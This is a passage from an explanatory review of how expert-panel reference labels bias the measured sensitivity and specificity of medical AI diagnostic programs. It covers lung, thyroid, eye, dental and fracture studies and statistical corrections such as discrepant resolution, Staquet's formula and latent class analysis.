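| Majority vote of seven | 83.8% / 87.9% | 86.6% / 87.3% | 94.6% / 85.5% |
| Discussion between two | 84.6% / 84.7% | 88.5% / 85.0% | 97.5% / 83.5% |
| Discussion between three | 84.8% / 84.9% | 88.5% / 85.2% | 94.1% / 82.1% |
| Latent class analysis | 83.2% / 89.6% | 88.3% / 90.8% | 97.4% / 90.0% |

The latent class standard came closest to the confirmed diagnoses, but it overstated the program's sensitivity by about 15 points, more than the majority vote did. A more accurate standard can still produce a more biased score, because the bias also depends on which cancers the standard and the program both miss.

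### Why the program seemed to help less

The ten other radiologists read all the radiographs without help and, a month later, read them again with the program's marks available. Measured against the confirmed diagnoses, the program raised their sensitivity by 6.4 points and their specificity by 3.5 points. Measured against the majority vote, sensitivity rose by 2.8 points and specificity fell by 0.6. Sensitivity rose by between 3.4 and 3.9 points under three of the other standards and by 5.1 points under latent class analysis. Chance could explain the difference between 5.1 and 6.4.

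The same round numbers explain the missing benefit. A gain of 6.4 points on 50 cancers means each radiologist found about three more cancers with the program's help. A gain of 2.8 points on the panel's 34 cancers is only about one more. The panel had missed the other two cancers, so under its labels they count as new false alarms. The radiologists also raised about two fewer false alarms on the normal radiographs. These changes roughly cancel out, so specificity appears unchanged under the panel's labels although it improved.

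Scoring against the expert labels also made the program's lead over the unaided radiologists look much smaller. Against the confirmed diagnoses, the program was right on 91.0% of radiographs and the radiologists on 80.3%. Against the majority vote, the figures were 88.6% and 86.5%.

Because only the labels changed between the rows of the table, this design isolates their effect better than any other. It is less good at isolating the program's effect on the radiologists, because all ten used the program on their second reading and may have improved partly from having seen the radiographs before. Two of the researchers had received grants from the program's maker, Lunit, and one held stock options in it. A finding that expert labels understate the product's benefit would benefit the company, but the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on who paid for the study.

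The size and even the direction of the distortion are specific to this set of radiographs, half of which showed cancer. In screening, where cancer is rare, even the 1.8% of normal radiographs that the three radiologists wrongly called cancer after discussion could outnumber the real cancers they found. Labels that overstated the program's sensitivity in Seoul could therefore understate it in screening.

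The normal radiographs also came from people with clear CT scans, so a specificity of 100% means that the program flagged none of the clear lungs. It does not measure how well the program distinguishes a harmless nodule from a cancer.

### A lung dataset labelled by radiologists

Research on LIDC-IDRI, the public collection of chest CT scans, usually addresses that harder task. In *Re-thinking and Re-labeling LIDC-IDRI for Robust Pulmonary Cancer Prediction*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) found 53 papers on using deep learning to classify lung nodules as benign or malignant, 40 of which used LIDC-IDRI.

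Several radiologists rated how likely each nodule in the collection was to be malignant, on a scale from 1 to 5. They had no clinical information, so the organisers told them to assume that every patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. Researchers commonly average the ratings, treat averages of 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, and exclude nodules with an average of 3.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on labels made in this way, then tested it on 180 other solid nodules, 90 benign and 90 malignant, all diagnosed by biopsy. The network correctly classified 88 of the 90 malignant nodules but only 21 of the 90 benign ones. Its overall accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for calling every nodule malignant.

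*Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports scores both inside and outside the collection. The outside test used 330 solid nodules removed by surgeons at Shanghai Chest Hospital, half of them malignant. The paper also tests five ways of turning the radiologists' ratings into labels.

| Average ratings counted as malignant | AUC on LIDC-IDRI, against ratings | AUC on removed nodules, against pathology | Sensitivity on removed nodules | Specificity on removed nodules |
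|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 100% | 1% |
| 3 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 100% | 1% |
| 4 and 5, leaving out 3 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 89% | 32% |
| 4 and 5, with 3 as benign | 0.87 | 0.71 | 80% | 53% |
| 5 only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 33% | 94% |

Specificity on the removed nodules runs from 1% to 94%, depending on where the researchers set the boundary between benign and malignant ratings. The low specificity in the 180-nodule test therefore partly reflects the program's cut-off, and a different cut-off would have cleared more benign nodules but missed more cancers. The AUC, which does not depend on any one cut-off, also fell in all five versions, by between 0.14 and 0.37, so the program was worse at telling benign from malignant nodules in the surgical patients.

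### Wrong labels or harder nodules

Zhang, Gu and colleagues suspected that the radiologists had been too ready to call nodules malignant, and tried to correct the labels. They trained a second network to measure how similar two nodules are, using the nodules with a biopsy diagnosis. They then relabelled each LIDC-IDRI nodule with the average diagnosis of the fifth of the biopsied nodules most similar to it. More than half of the nodules that the radiologists had rated 4 were relabelled benign. In all, the new labels were benign for 748 nodules and malignant for 174.

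A program trained on the new labels found 61 of the 90 cancers in the biopsy set and cleared 60 of the 90 benign nodules, compared with 88 and 21 with the old labels. The new results are far better balanced, but the share of nodules classified correctly rose only from 61% to 67%, so the relabelling may have moved the cut-off more than it corrected mistakes. Nobody has tissue diagnoses to check the new labels against, and Zhang, Gu and colleagues write that the labels "should always remain suspect" until clinical information becomes available.

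A second explanation is that the test nodules were harder. Doctors had decided to biopsy or remove every benign nodule in the two test sets, presumably because most of them looked worrying. The LIDC-IDRI nodules were selected in the opposite way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues began with 919 solid nodules and discarded 233 because the radiologists' ratings differed too much. Another 338 had an average rating of 3. The version without those contains 348 nodules, 38% of the original number, on which radiologists had agreed and felt fairly sure.

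The program therefore had easy cases inside the collection and difficult ones outside it, a spectrum effect that would have lowered its score even if every rating had been correct.

Another experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They trained the same kind of network on the surgical nodules, with pathology as the label, and tested it on surgical nodules it had not seen. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the network trained on radiologists' ratings. If wrong labels were the main reason for the drop, the network trained on pathology should have done clearly better. But each network had no more than about 350 nodules to learn from, and correct labels might help more in a larger set.

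Zhang, Chen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same results. They think radiologists rate nodules by visible features such as size, shape and brightness, which a network can easily learn to do, while what a pathologist sees in the tissue may barely show on a CT scan. If they are right, no reader, human or machine, could classify some of the surgical nodules from their scans. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a selection effect, because nodules that can be clearly diagnosed from a scan are seldom removed.

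Neither paper can show how often the LIDC-IDRI ratings are wrong, because that would require radiologists' ratings and pathology for the same nodules. The collection includes diagnoses for only 157 patients and records them by patient, so researchers cannot always match a diagnosis to one nodule.

Some developers nevertheless treat the weakness of radiologists' labels as settled. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of Median Technologies, reports on a lung screening program that outscored radiologists. It argues that the program therefore "inherently outperforms" programs trained on radiologists' assessments. This does not follow, because a program trained on several radiologists' ratings might also beat a single radiologist. The Shanghai results show no advantage from pathology labels alone, at least with a few hundred nodules. Bodard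 and colleagues had 25,709 scans for training and testing, and the size of that dataset may explain much of their program's success.

### An eye tumour study that used both standards

De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, planned to report agreement with experts separately from accuracy against histopathology. They studied 90 growths on the surface of the eye, all with a tissue diagnosis. Forty were cancers or their precursors and 50 were benign. They gave ChatGPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, photographs, scans and a written description of each growth, and asked it to choose one of five diagnoses.

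The model's classification of growths as benign or not matched histopathology for 71 of the 90 (78.9%). It correctly identified 33 of the 40 cancers and precursors and 38 of the 50 benign growths. De Luca and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 for the model's agreement with the consensus of three eye specialists.

These two figures are closer than they look, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. The model called 45 growths neoplastic and 45 benign, so it would be expected to agree with histopathology on half of the 90 by chance. It agreed on 78.9%, which is 58% of the way from 50% to perfect agreement, so its kappa against histopathology is also 0.58.

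The match may be a coincidence, or the published figure may measure agreement with histopathology. De Luca and colleagues say in their methods that they used kappa to measure agreement with the reference standard, which was histopathology, but in their results they call it agreement with the experts. They kept no case-by-case record of the model's answers, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figure.

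Even if the model did agree equally well with both, this would not show that the experts agreed with the pathologists. Suppose the model differed from each of them on 19 growths. If these were the same 19, the experts and pathologists agreed on all 90 diagnoses. If none overlapped, they disagreed on 38. De Luca and colleagues do not report how often the experts' consensus matched histopathology, which would have shown how good an expert standard would have been here.

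The three experts who formed the consensus had also written the descriptions that the model read, including those of the eye scans. They did not know the tissue diagnoses, but if they misread a scan, the mistake could appear in both the model's input and the consensus, which would tend to raise the model's agreement with them. With only the photographs and scans, the model got 63 of the 90 growths right, and with only the descriptions it got about 54 right. De Luca and colleagues did not publish the model's agreement with the experts in those conditions, which would have shown how much the descriptions affected it.

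### One dental product in two studies

The commercial dental program described earlier had a sensitivity of 92.3% in one study and 47.9% in another, but the studies differed in their patients as well as their reference standards. Other figures in the review by Alkhattab and Bokhary allow a rough estimate of how much of the 44-point gap the reference standards could explain.

In a series of 1,508 teeth, ordinary radiographs showed 55% of the affected teeth that cone-beam CT revealed. In the 339-tooth study of the program, clinicians found 65.3%. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the program tends to miss the same teeth as human readers, marking 92.3% of the affected teeth they notice but only 2% of those they miss. It would detect 52% of the affected teeth if readers notice 55%, and 61% if they notice 65.3%.

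If these assumptions hold, which neither study tested, changing the labels would account for 31 to 41 of the 44 points. Harder cases, a different version of the product or chance could explain the rest. Chance could matter a good deal, since the higher figure comes from a study of only 60 teeth.

The comparison within the 339-tooth study is more reliable because the program and the clinicians were scored on the same teeth against the same labels. If the labels had come from other people reading the radiographs, they could have hidden that the clinicians outperformed the program.

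### Pooled studies that found little difference

Two reviews that pooled many studies looked for an effect of the reference standard on scores and found little, although the score changes in these experiments are large enough that one might expect to see it.

Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, combined 15 studies of programs that detect fractures on radiographs. In the eight studies where a group of at least two experts set the reference standard, the programs' pooled sensitivity was 92% and their specificity 89%. In the seven that used other methods, both figures were 90%. The difference is small, though Husarek and colleagues did not test it statistically.

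However, their grouping does not separate expert readings from a better reference standard. In six of the seven "other" studies, the reference standard also rested on the radiograph, as read by a single expert, described in the written report, or assessed by a combination of people and an AI program. The comparison is mainly between several people reading a radiograph and one person reading it. A small difference would be expected from the Seoul experiment, where a panel of nine found hardly more cancers than a panel of three.

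Two studies, one in each group, used CT to establish whether a bone was broken, and they had the lowest sensitivities in the review. A program for chest radiographs found 42% of fractures, and a program for hands and wrists found 72%. The reference standard probably accounts for only part of the first result, because rib fractures are hard to see on a radiograph and the pooled sensitivity for ribs was only 66%. The second result is stronger evidence that the standard matters, because the pooled sensitivity for hands and wrists was 95%. However, patients who have a CT scan of the wrist may have unusually subtle fractures, which would lower sensitivity under any standard.

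Letting an AI program influence its own reference labels may raise its measured sensitivity. In the review by Husarek and colleagues, two studies judged to be at high risk of bias had a pooled sensitivity of 98%, the highest of any risk group. One of them used a reference standard that combined the radiology report with the AI program's answer. The six low-risk studies averaged 87%, but they included both of the CT studies, so the difference cannot be attributed to study quality alone.

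*Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* (Gatta, Gatta and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of tissue evidence, cytology and histology. It pooled studies that tested ultrasound programs on data from outside their training sets. The programs had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 87% against cytology, and 86% and 82% against histology. A regression analysis found that chance could explain both differences (p = 0.238 for sensitivity and 0.188 for specificity). Gatta and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference standard did not substantially affect performance.

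There is good reason to expect a small effect here, because the review excluded every nodule with an indeterminate diagnosis, and cytology and histology are most likely to disagree on those. The low rates of missed cancer in the follow-up series suggest that cytology should usually agree with surgery on the remaining nodules. The review can therefore support using clearly benign or clearly malignant cytology as a label, but not using cytology for all nodules.

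The grouping was also less clean than the names suggest. Gatta and colleagues count six studies in the cytology group but cite seven, and their table lists four of the seven as using both cytology and histology. Mixing the standards would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. The regression results are also hard to reconcile with the pooled figures, because the published coefficients, taken at face value, imply a gap of about one percentage point and the pooled figures show five.

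If the five-point gap is real, it is more likely caused by how patients were selected for surgery than by wrong labels. In that case, the programs could score lower against histology even though histology is the more accurate standard.

Pooling can also hide large effects, because an expert panel's mistakes can raise a program's apparent sensitivity in one study and lower it in another. Across 15 studies of different bones, products and patients, these effects could cancel out and leave an average near 90% for every kind of standard. The reviews therefore give good reason to doubt that expert labels inflate every published score by a similar amount, but any one study could still be distorted as much as the one in Seoul, where the patients and the program's answers stayed the same.

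## Can a test labelled by experts show that an AI is better than experts?

Papers often score a program and a group of radiologists against an expert panel's labels and report that the program did better. There is a simple argument that such a study cannot show the program to be better than experts:

1. The study counts an answer as correct if it matches the panel's label.
2. The panel is sometimes wrong.
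3. When the panel is wrong and the program is right, the study counts the program's answer as an error.
4. An exact copy of the panel therefore gets a perfect score, and any program more accurate than the panel gets a lower one.

The earlier example of 1,000 thyroid nodules shows how large the penalty can be. The panel found 160 of the 200 cancers and wrongly called 80 of the 800 benign nodules malignant. The table compares three programs judged by that panel's labels.

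| Program | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the panel | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect program | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Earlier program, with errors independent of the panel's | 90% | 80% | 66.7% | 76.3% |

The perfect program marks 160 of the 240 nodules that the panel called malignant. It clears the other 80 because they are benign, but they are recorded as missed cancers. It also marks the 40 cancers that the panel missed, and these count as false alarms.

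The stronger program's measured sensitivity is no higher than that of the weaker program, which misses 20 cancers. The weaker program marks 16 fewer of the cancers that the panel found, but it also marks 16 of the panel's 80 false alarms, which the test counts as cancers.

A test labelled by experts cannot show that a program is better than the panel that wrote the labels. The program can at best tie with the panel, and only by repeating all its mistakes. Most papers, though, compare the program with other radiologists, who did not write the labels and can also be marked wrong.

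### When a win over ordinary readers is believable

Suppose an ordinary radiologist reads the same 1,000 nodules with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 70%, and makes errors independently of the panel. Measured against the panel's labels, the radiologist has a sensitivity of 60.0% and a specificity of 67.6%. The program, whose true sensitivity is 90% and specificity 80%, scores 66.7% and 76.3%. The program's measured lead is smaller than its true lead, but it still scores higher than the radiologist on both measures.

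If the panel's errors are independent of those of the AI and the readers, the panel does not have to be more accurate than the readers. As long as it does better than chance, whichever of the AI and the readers has the higher sum of sensitivity and specificity will also have the higher sum when scored against the panel's labels. A more accurate panel still makes the result safer, because it makes fewer errors that the AI or the readers could share.

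When an AI shares the panel's mistakes, the test can rank it above a more accurate radiologist. Suppose a program copies the panel exactly, finding 160 of the 200 cancers and raising 80 false alarms. A radiologist whose errors are independent of the panel's finds 180 of the cancers and also raises 80 false alarms, so the radiologist is better. Measured against the panel's labels, however, the radiologist has a sensitivity of 63.3% and a specificity of 85.8%, while the program has 100% for both.

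The result therefore depends partly on whether the program or the readers have more in common with the panel. If the readers do, their scores rise and the program's lead shrinks, as it did in the Seoul experiment with chest radiographs. If the program still scores higher, its lead is probably real. A lead is harder to trust if the program learned from labels written by radiologists like those on the panel.

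A test labelled by experts can show that an AI is better than other experts if the labelling panel has better evidence than they do, because such a panel is seldom wrong. If 20% of the nodules are cancers, and the panel finds 98% of the cancers and clears 99% of the benign nodules, a perfect program would score 96.1% for sensitivity and 99.5% for specificity against the panel's labels. Suppose such a panel labels chest radiographs using CT scans taken the same week. A program that reads only the radiographs can then show that it beats radiologists who also read only the radiographs. The program is also less likely to share the panel's few mistakes than if the panel had used only the radiographs.

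### Proving superiority from disagreement between the experts

Sometimes disagreements among the experts on a panel are enough to show that an AI is more accurate than the average panel member. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) works out when imperfect human labels can prove this.

How often radiologists agree limits how accurate they can be on average. If two radiologists are each right on 90% of nodules, and tend to be right on the same ones, they must both be right, and therefore agree, at least 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). So if radiologists agree on only 81% of nodules, their average accuracy can be no higher than about 90%.

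Xu and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the program's accuracy. If, on nodules the panel gets wrong, the program is right more often than it repeats the panel's mistake, its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the panel. A program that matches the panel's combined label on 94% of nodules is then at least 94% accurate, so it beats the average radiologist, who is at most 90% accurate.

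The proof has practical limits. The strict version counts each reader as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which raises the ceiling to 93.5% for a panel of three. Even with the lower ceiling of 90%, Xu and colleagues' formula requires nearly 3,000 nodules to establish the four-point lead with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, but few reader studies have close to that many cases.

The floor also holds only if the program finds more than half of the cancers that the panel missed. This cannot be checked from the panel's labels, because they don't show where those cancers are. In Seoul, where the missed cancers were known, the program found only slightly more than half of them.

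Accuracy in this proof also means the share of all nodules classified correctly, so a program that calls every nodule benign could pass the test where cancer is rare. Xu and colleagues applied their method to language tasks, such as judging whether a text expresses a positive opinion, and concluded that several models were probably more accurate than the average human annotator. A medical version would need separate proofs for sensitivity and specificity.

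More often, panel labels support the smaller claim that a program agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. *Evaluation of a novel deep learning–based classifier for perifissural nodules* tested a program that recognises small, usually harmless lung nodules lying against the fissures between the lobes. Three readers classified 196 nodules, and their consensus was the reference standard. Agreement (kappa) between the program and the individual readers ranged from 0.62 to 0.75, and agreement between the readers ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. This is good evidence that the program could replace one of the readers at sorting nodules by appearance. Its sensitivity of 95.6% against the consensus does not show that it was better than the readers.

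### Rechecking only the cases where the AI and the panel disagree

Discrepant resolution, which the FDA warns against, can inflate a program's score even if the referee who settles the disagreements never makes a mistake.

In the example with independent errors, the program and the panel disagree on 260 of the 1,000 nodules. A flawless referee finds the following.

| Disagreement | Cancers | Benign nodules |
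|---|---|---|
| Program says malignant, panel says benign | 36 | 144 |
| Program says benign, panel says malignant | 16 | 64 |

After the researchers correct the labels, 212 nodules count as malignant, and the program marked 196 of them, a sensitivity of 92.5%. Of the 788 that count as benign, it cleared 644, a specificity of 81.7%. Both figures are higher than the program's true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80%.

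The excess comes from the 740 nodules that nobody rechecked. These include 16 benign nodules that both the program and the panel called malignant, and four cancers that both called benign. The study counts all 20 as correct answers by the program. Even a flawless referee would remove only the errors that the panel made alone, and the shared errors would still count as correct, so the corrected scores could be too high but never too low.

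The correction overstates the program's accuracy more when the program shares more of the panel's mistakes. If the program shares as many of them as possible, the correction leaves its sensitivity at 100% and raises its specificity from 86.8% to 89.2%, against a true 80%. An exact copy of the panel never disagrees with it, so nothing is rechecked and the copy keeps its perfect score. The perfect program also reaches 100% after the correction, so the two now look equally good.

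*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, a study of laboratory tests, likewise finds that the method usually overestimates performance. If the referee can make mistakes, the method can either overestimate or underestimate performance. For example, a third radiologist who has learned the same warning signs as the panel will often agree with the panel, even when the program is right.

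Rechecking the disagreements is still a sound way to find out which is better. When the program and the panel agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those nodules don't affect the comparison. In the table, the program found 36 cancers that the panel missed, and the panel found 16 that the program missed, so the program found 20 more. It also raised 80 more false alarms (144 against 64). These differences are exact, although the referee saw only the 260 nodules on which the two disagreed. A study could use them to claim that a program finds more cancers than an expert panel, if the referee's evidence is independent of both and the referee doesn't know which answer came from which. But it could not use the corrected labels to state the program's sensitivity.

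To estimate sensitivity and specificity as well, the FDA suggests also applying the reference standard to a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Suppose the referee checks a quarter of them, 40 of the 160 nodules that both called malignant and 145 of the 580 that both called benign. On average, the referee finds four benign nodules in the first sample and one cancer in the second. Multiplying these counts by four gives the shared errors, 16 in the first group and four in the second, and the estimates return to 90% and 80%. The referee judges 445 nodules instead of 1,000.

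The estimate of sensitivity then depends heavily on that one cancer. If the sample of 145 contained none, the estimate would be 91.8%, and if it contained two, 88.2%. A biopsy is also hard to justify when the program and the panel both called a nodule benign, so follow-up may be the only acceptable check.

### Studies in which the experts compete

A more direct design tests the experts as well as the AI and checks both against tissue or follow-up. *Management of Thyroid Nodules Seen on US Images* (2019), an early thyroid example, compared a program with the consensus of three experts. Kim, Oke and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT*, gave radiologists and lung physicians a program's risk score. In *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment*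 (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), junior radiologists read surgically removed lung nodules with and without a program.

| Study | Test cases | Evidence that a nodule was benign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Management of Thyroid Nodules Seen on US Images* | 99 thyroid nodules, 15 malignant | Conclusive needle cytology or surgical histology | Specificity 52% for the program, 51% for the experts; each found 13 cancers |
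| Kim and colleagues | 300 lung nodules, 150 malignant | Histology, or else disappearance or two years of unchanged diameter | Readers' AUC 0.82 alone, 0.89 with the program |
| Zhu and colleagues | 463 lung nodules, 241 malignant | Surgical pathology for every nodule | AUC 0.95 for the program; readers 0.67 alone, 0.78 with it |

In the thyroid study, the three experts belonged to the committee behind ACR TI-RADS, an American counterpart of the European scale for rating nodules on ultrasound. The program and the experts each decided which nodules needed a biopsy. The experts would have biopsied 54 of the 99 nodules, 41 of them benign. If their consensus had been the reference standard, all 54 would have counted as positive and the experts would have had a perfect score. Because the study used cytology and histology instead, the experts could score lower than the program. The two nearly tied,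 with the program correctly ruling out biopsy for 44 of the 84 benign nodules and the experts for 43.

Nine other radiologists averaged a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 48%. The program had a higher specificity than seven of them. But the test included only 15 cancers, so the confidence interval for the program's sensitivity ran from 67% to 100%, and one undetected cancer among the nodules with benign cytology would have changed its sensitivity by several points. The study supports its title's claim that the program may match radiologists. Weng, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues (2023) later tested the program on new data in *Deep learning for classification of thyroid nodules on ultrasound*, and again found it similar to the four radiologists they compared it with.

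Kim and colleagues tested whether a program improves doctors' judgement, not whether it is better than doctors. Six radiologists and six lung physicians estimated each nodule's risk of cancer on a 100-point scale, then saw the program's score from 1 to 10 and gave a second estimate. All 12 had a higher AUC with the program. When a risk above 65%, the level at which guidelines consider surgery, was counted as positive, each reader found on average 16 more of the 150 cancers with the program and raised about four fewer false alarms.

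The reference standard for the benign nodules is reasonably strong, because 82% of the nodules in the study were solid, the type for which a two-year check works best. The reading procedure is a bigger concern. Readers gave their second estimate immediately after the first, so some of the gain could come from looking again, and no group took a second look without the program. Optellum, which makes the program, paid for the study, but researchers who were neither its employees nor its consultants analysed the data.

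Zhu and colleagues separated the two readings by four weeks and had half of the readers use the program first. Their labels were the most reliable of the three studies, because every nodule, benign or malignant, had been removed and examined. The program alone had a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 85.1%, compared with 69.3% and 60.5% for the 12 readers without help. With its help, the readers reached 76.9% and 73.1%, still below the program alone.

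This is strong evidence that the program beat these readers on these nodules. But the readers had only one to five years' experience, and Zhu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether junior radiologists with the program can match senior ones. Like other surgical series, the set lacked most of the easy benign nodules. The researchers also dropped some malignant cases to make the benign and malignant groups nearly equal in size. Several of the researchers work for Deepwise, the company behind the program.

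To check whether testing on surgical patients had inflated the program's accuracy, Zhu and colleagues also ran it on 17,892 nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, where follow-up could confirm that a nodule was benign. Only 6% of these were malignant. The AUC was 0.943, almost the same as in the surgical patients. No radiologists read this second set, so it supports the program's accuracy but not its lead over radiologists, which could well be smaller on ordinary nodules.

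Comparison with surgical pathology also showed that the program and the readers shared errors. The program's AUC was 0.994 on nodules that more than two-thirds of the unaided readers classified correctly, but 0.644 on those that fewer than a third got right. A panel of such readers would have labelled many of the hardest nodules wrongly, and the program would often have agreed with the wrong labels.

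### How strong the reader studies are

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) covers 34 studies in which clinicians looked for cancer on scans with and without AI. Twelve used group consensus as the reference standard, and one used a single senior radiologist. Ten of the 12 were about the lung, where the Seoul experiment suggests that expert labels can seriously distort the result.

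Some of these panels' labels may be more reliable than the word "consensus" suggests. In one Japanese study, the cancers came from patients with a surgical diagnosis, so the radiologists were probably marking where a known tumour was visible. Conversely, a review can list a study under histopathology when tissue confirmed only some of its cases. Zhao and colleagues list the study by Kim and colleagues under "histopathological diagnosis", although some of its benign nodules had only follow-up.

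Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, and rated four of those as high concern. Most of the concerns were about the order of the readings. Four studies had no gap between the unaided and aided readings, and another four did not report how they had prevented readers from remembering the cases. Zhao and colleagues considered the reference standards generally low-risk, because in most studies neither the participating clinicians nor the AI had helped to set them. That rules out incorporation bias, but the reference standard could still contain the same mistakes that the clinicians or the AI make.

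On average, half of the patients in these studies had cancer, far more than in ordinary practice, and readers who notice this may call more scans suspicious. The studies were also small, with a median of about 160 images and between five and six readers.

Pooling 23 of the studies, Zhao and colleagues found that sensitivity rose from 67% without AI to 79% with it, and specificity from 82% to 87%. They describe the overall improvement as not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against a benefit because they compared two pooled averages. The same clinicians usually read the same images twice, so analysing the change within each study would detect smaller effects, but only two studies published the figures needed to do this. The gain remained when the reviewers left out seven studies that had no gap between readings or gave no information about their order, with sensitivity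 rising from 61% to 74%. They did not report a separate result for the studies that used pathology, so it is unclear from the review how much of the gain depends on labels written by experts.

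## Methods for uncertain labels, and what a study should report

Many researchers have no tissue or long follow-up for most of their patients, so they must use labels they know are partly wrong. Several statistical methods allow for these errors, but each depends on an assumption that the labels alone cannot confirm.

### Correcting for known error rates

In 1981, Maurice Staquet and three colleagues published a formula for calculating a test's true accuracy when researchers know how often the reference standard is wrong. It can be applied to the earlier example of 1,000 thyroid nodules, where the panel of radiologists has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The panel called 240 nodules malignant. The program marked 340, and the panel called 180 of those benign.

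If all 340 marked nodules were benign, the panel would have called about 306 of them (90%) benign. It called 126 fewer benign, so some must be cancers. The panel calls 90% of benign nodules benign but only 20% of cancers, so each cancer lowers the count by 0.7 on average, and the marked nodules include 126 ÷ 0.7 = 180 cancers. Similarly, if all 1,000 nodules were benign, the panel would have called about 100 malignant. It called 140 more, which gives 140 ÷ 0.7 = 200 cancers in total. The program therefore found 180 of 200 cancers, a true sensitivity of 90%.

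The 0.7 cancels out, so the formula for sensitivity needs only the panel's specificity, SpR. P(T+) is the share of nodules that the program marks, P(R+) the share that the panel calls malignant, and P(T+,R−) the share that the program marks and the panel calls benign.

True sensitivity = [P(T+) × SpR − P(T+,R−)] ÷ [P(R+) − 1 + SpR]

For the 1,000 nodules, the corrected sensitivity is (0.34 × 0.9 − 0.18) ÷ (0.24 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.126 ÷ 0.14, which is 90%. A matching formula for specificity uses the panel's sensitivity and gives the correct value of 80%.

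The formula assumes that the program and the panel make independent errors. When their errors overlapped as much as possible, the program still marked 340 nodules, but the panel called only 100 of them benign. The formula then gives a sensitivity of (0.306 − 0.10) ÷ 0.14 = 147%.

Researchers can tell that something is wrong when the formula gives an impossible result, above 100%, but this happens only when there are more than 34 shared errors. With 30 shared errors instead of the 20 expected by chance, the formula gives 97%, which looks believable but is seven points too high.

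A small mistake about the panel's specificity can matter as much. The researchers would calculate a sensitivity of 83% if they assumed a specificity of 92%, but 99% if they assumed 88%.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found the formula accurate in simulations with independent errors and also applied it to published data. In one study, doctors tested 261 people with HIV for precancerous changes in the anus, using an examination of loose cells as the index test and a biopsy as the reference standard. The correction raised the estimated sensitivity of the cell test from 65% to 89%. However, the error rates assumed for the biopsy came from a study of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, and biopsies may not be equally reliable in both places.

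After correction for the examiner's errors, two devices for finding decay in children's milk teeth had impossible sensitivities of 104% and 109%. The examiner saw deep decay in 21 of 407 teeth, of which one device marked 20 and the other marked all 21. The examiner's assumed specificity of 99.5% implies about two false alarms, and a device with independent errors would probably not have marked those teeth. The devices may have wrongly marked the same teeth as the examiner, or the examiner may have raised no false alarms. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues show that impossible values can occur even with independent errors, so these results do not prove that the errors were related.

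Such values are most likely when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients have the condition. For milder decay, which the examiner saw in 92% of the teeth, the formula gave an estimate of 120%. Most screening studies fall below the 10% limit, so the correction is least reliable in screening, where a panel's false alarms distort measured sensitivity the most.

### Estimating the raters' errors from their agreement

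Researchers can estimate unknown rater error rates by latent class analysis. They assume that each nodule belongs to one of two hidden classes, and look for the error rates that best explain how often the raters agreed. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used version of this method in 1979.

Suppose radiologists A, B and C each judge 100 nodules, half of them malignant. A is right on 90% of them, B and C are each right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Each radiologist is as accurate on cancers as on benign nodules. The researchers don't know the three accuracies. They know only that all three radiologists agreed on 45 nodules, that A was outvoted on 13, B on 21, and C on another 21.

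1. *Give each nodule a provisional label.* The majority vote will do.
2. *Estimate each radiologist's accuracy from those labels.* A matches the majority on 87 nodules, and B and C on 79 each.
3. *Reweight the labels.* Take a nodule on which B and C outvoted A. If A is right, the other two are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.038. If A is wrong, the others are both right, which has a probability of 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.081. The chance that A is right is therefore 0.038 out of 0.119, or 32%, and the nodule now counts as 32% A's answer and 68% the others' answer.
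4. *Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.* In the next round, A gets 0.32 of a correct answer for each of those 13 nodules, where the majority vote gave none.

| Round | Chance that A is right when outvoted | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 87% | 79% |
| 1 | 32% | 85% | 74% |
| 2 | 41% | 85% | 73% |
| 7 | 51% | 87% | 71% |
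| Final | 62% | 90% | 70% |

From the seventh round on, A's opinion outweighs B's and C's combined. The calculation can identify A as the best reader because A agrees with B on 66 nodules and with C on 66, whereas B and C agree with each other on only 58. The final labels follow A on every nodule, so 90 are right, compared with about 87 under the majority vote.

Two raters are too few to estimate each one's accuracy from their agreement alone. If only A and B had read the nodules, the researchers would know only that the two agreed on 66% of them. Accuracies of 90% and 70% would produce that figure, as would 100% and 66%, or 80% and 77%.

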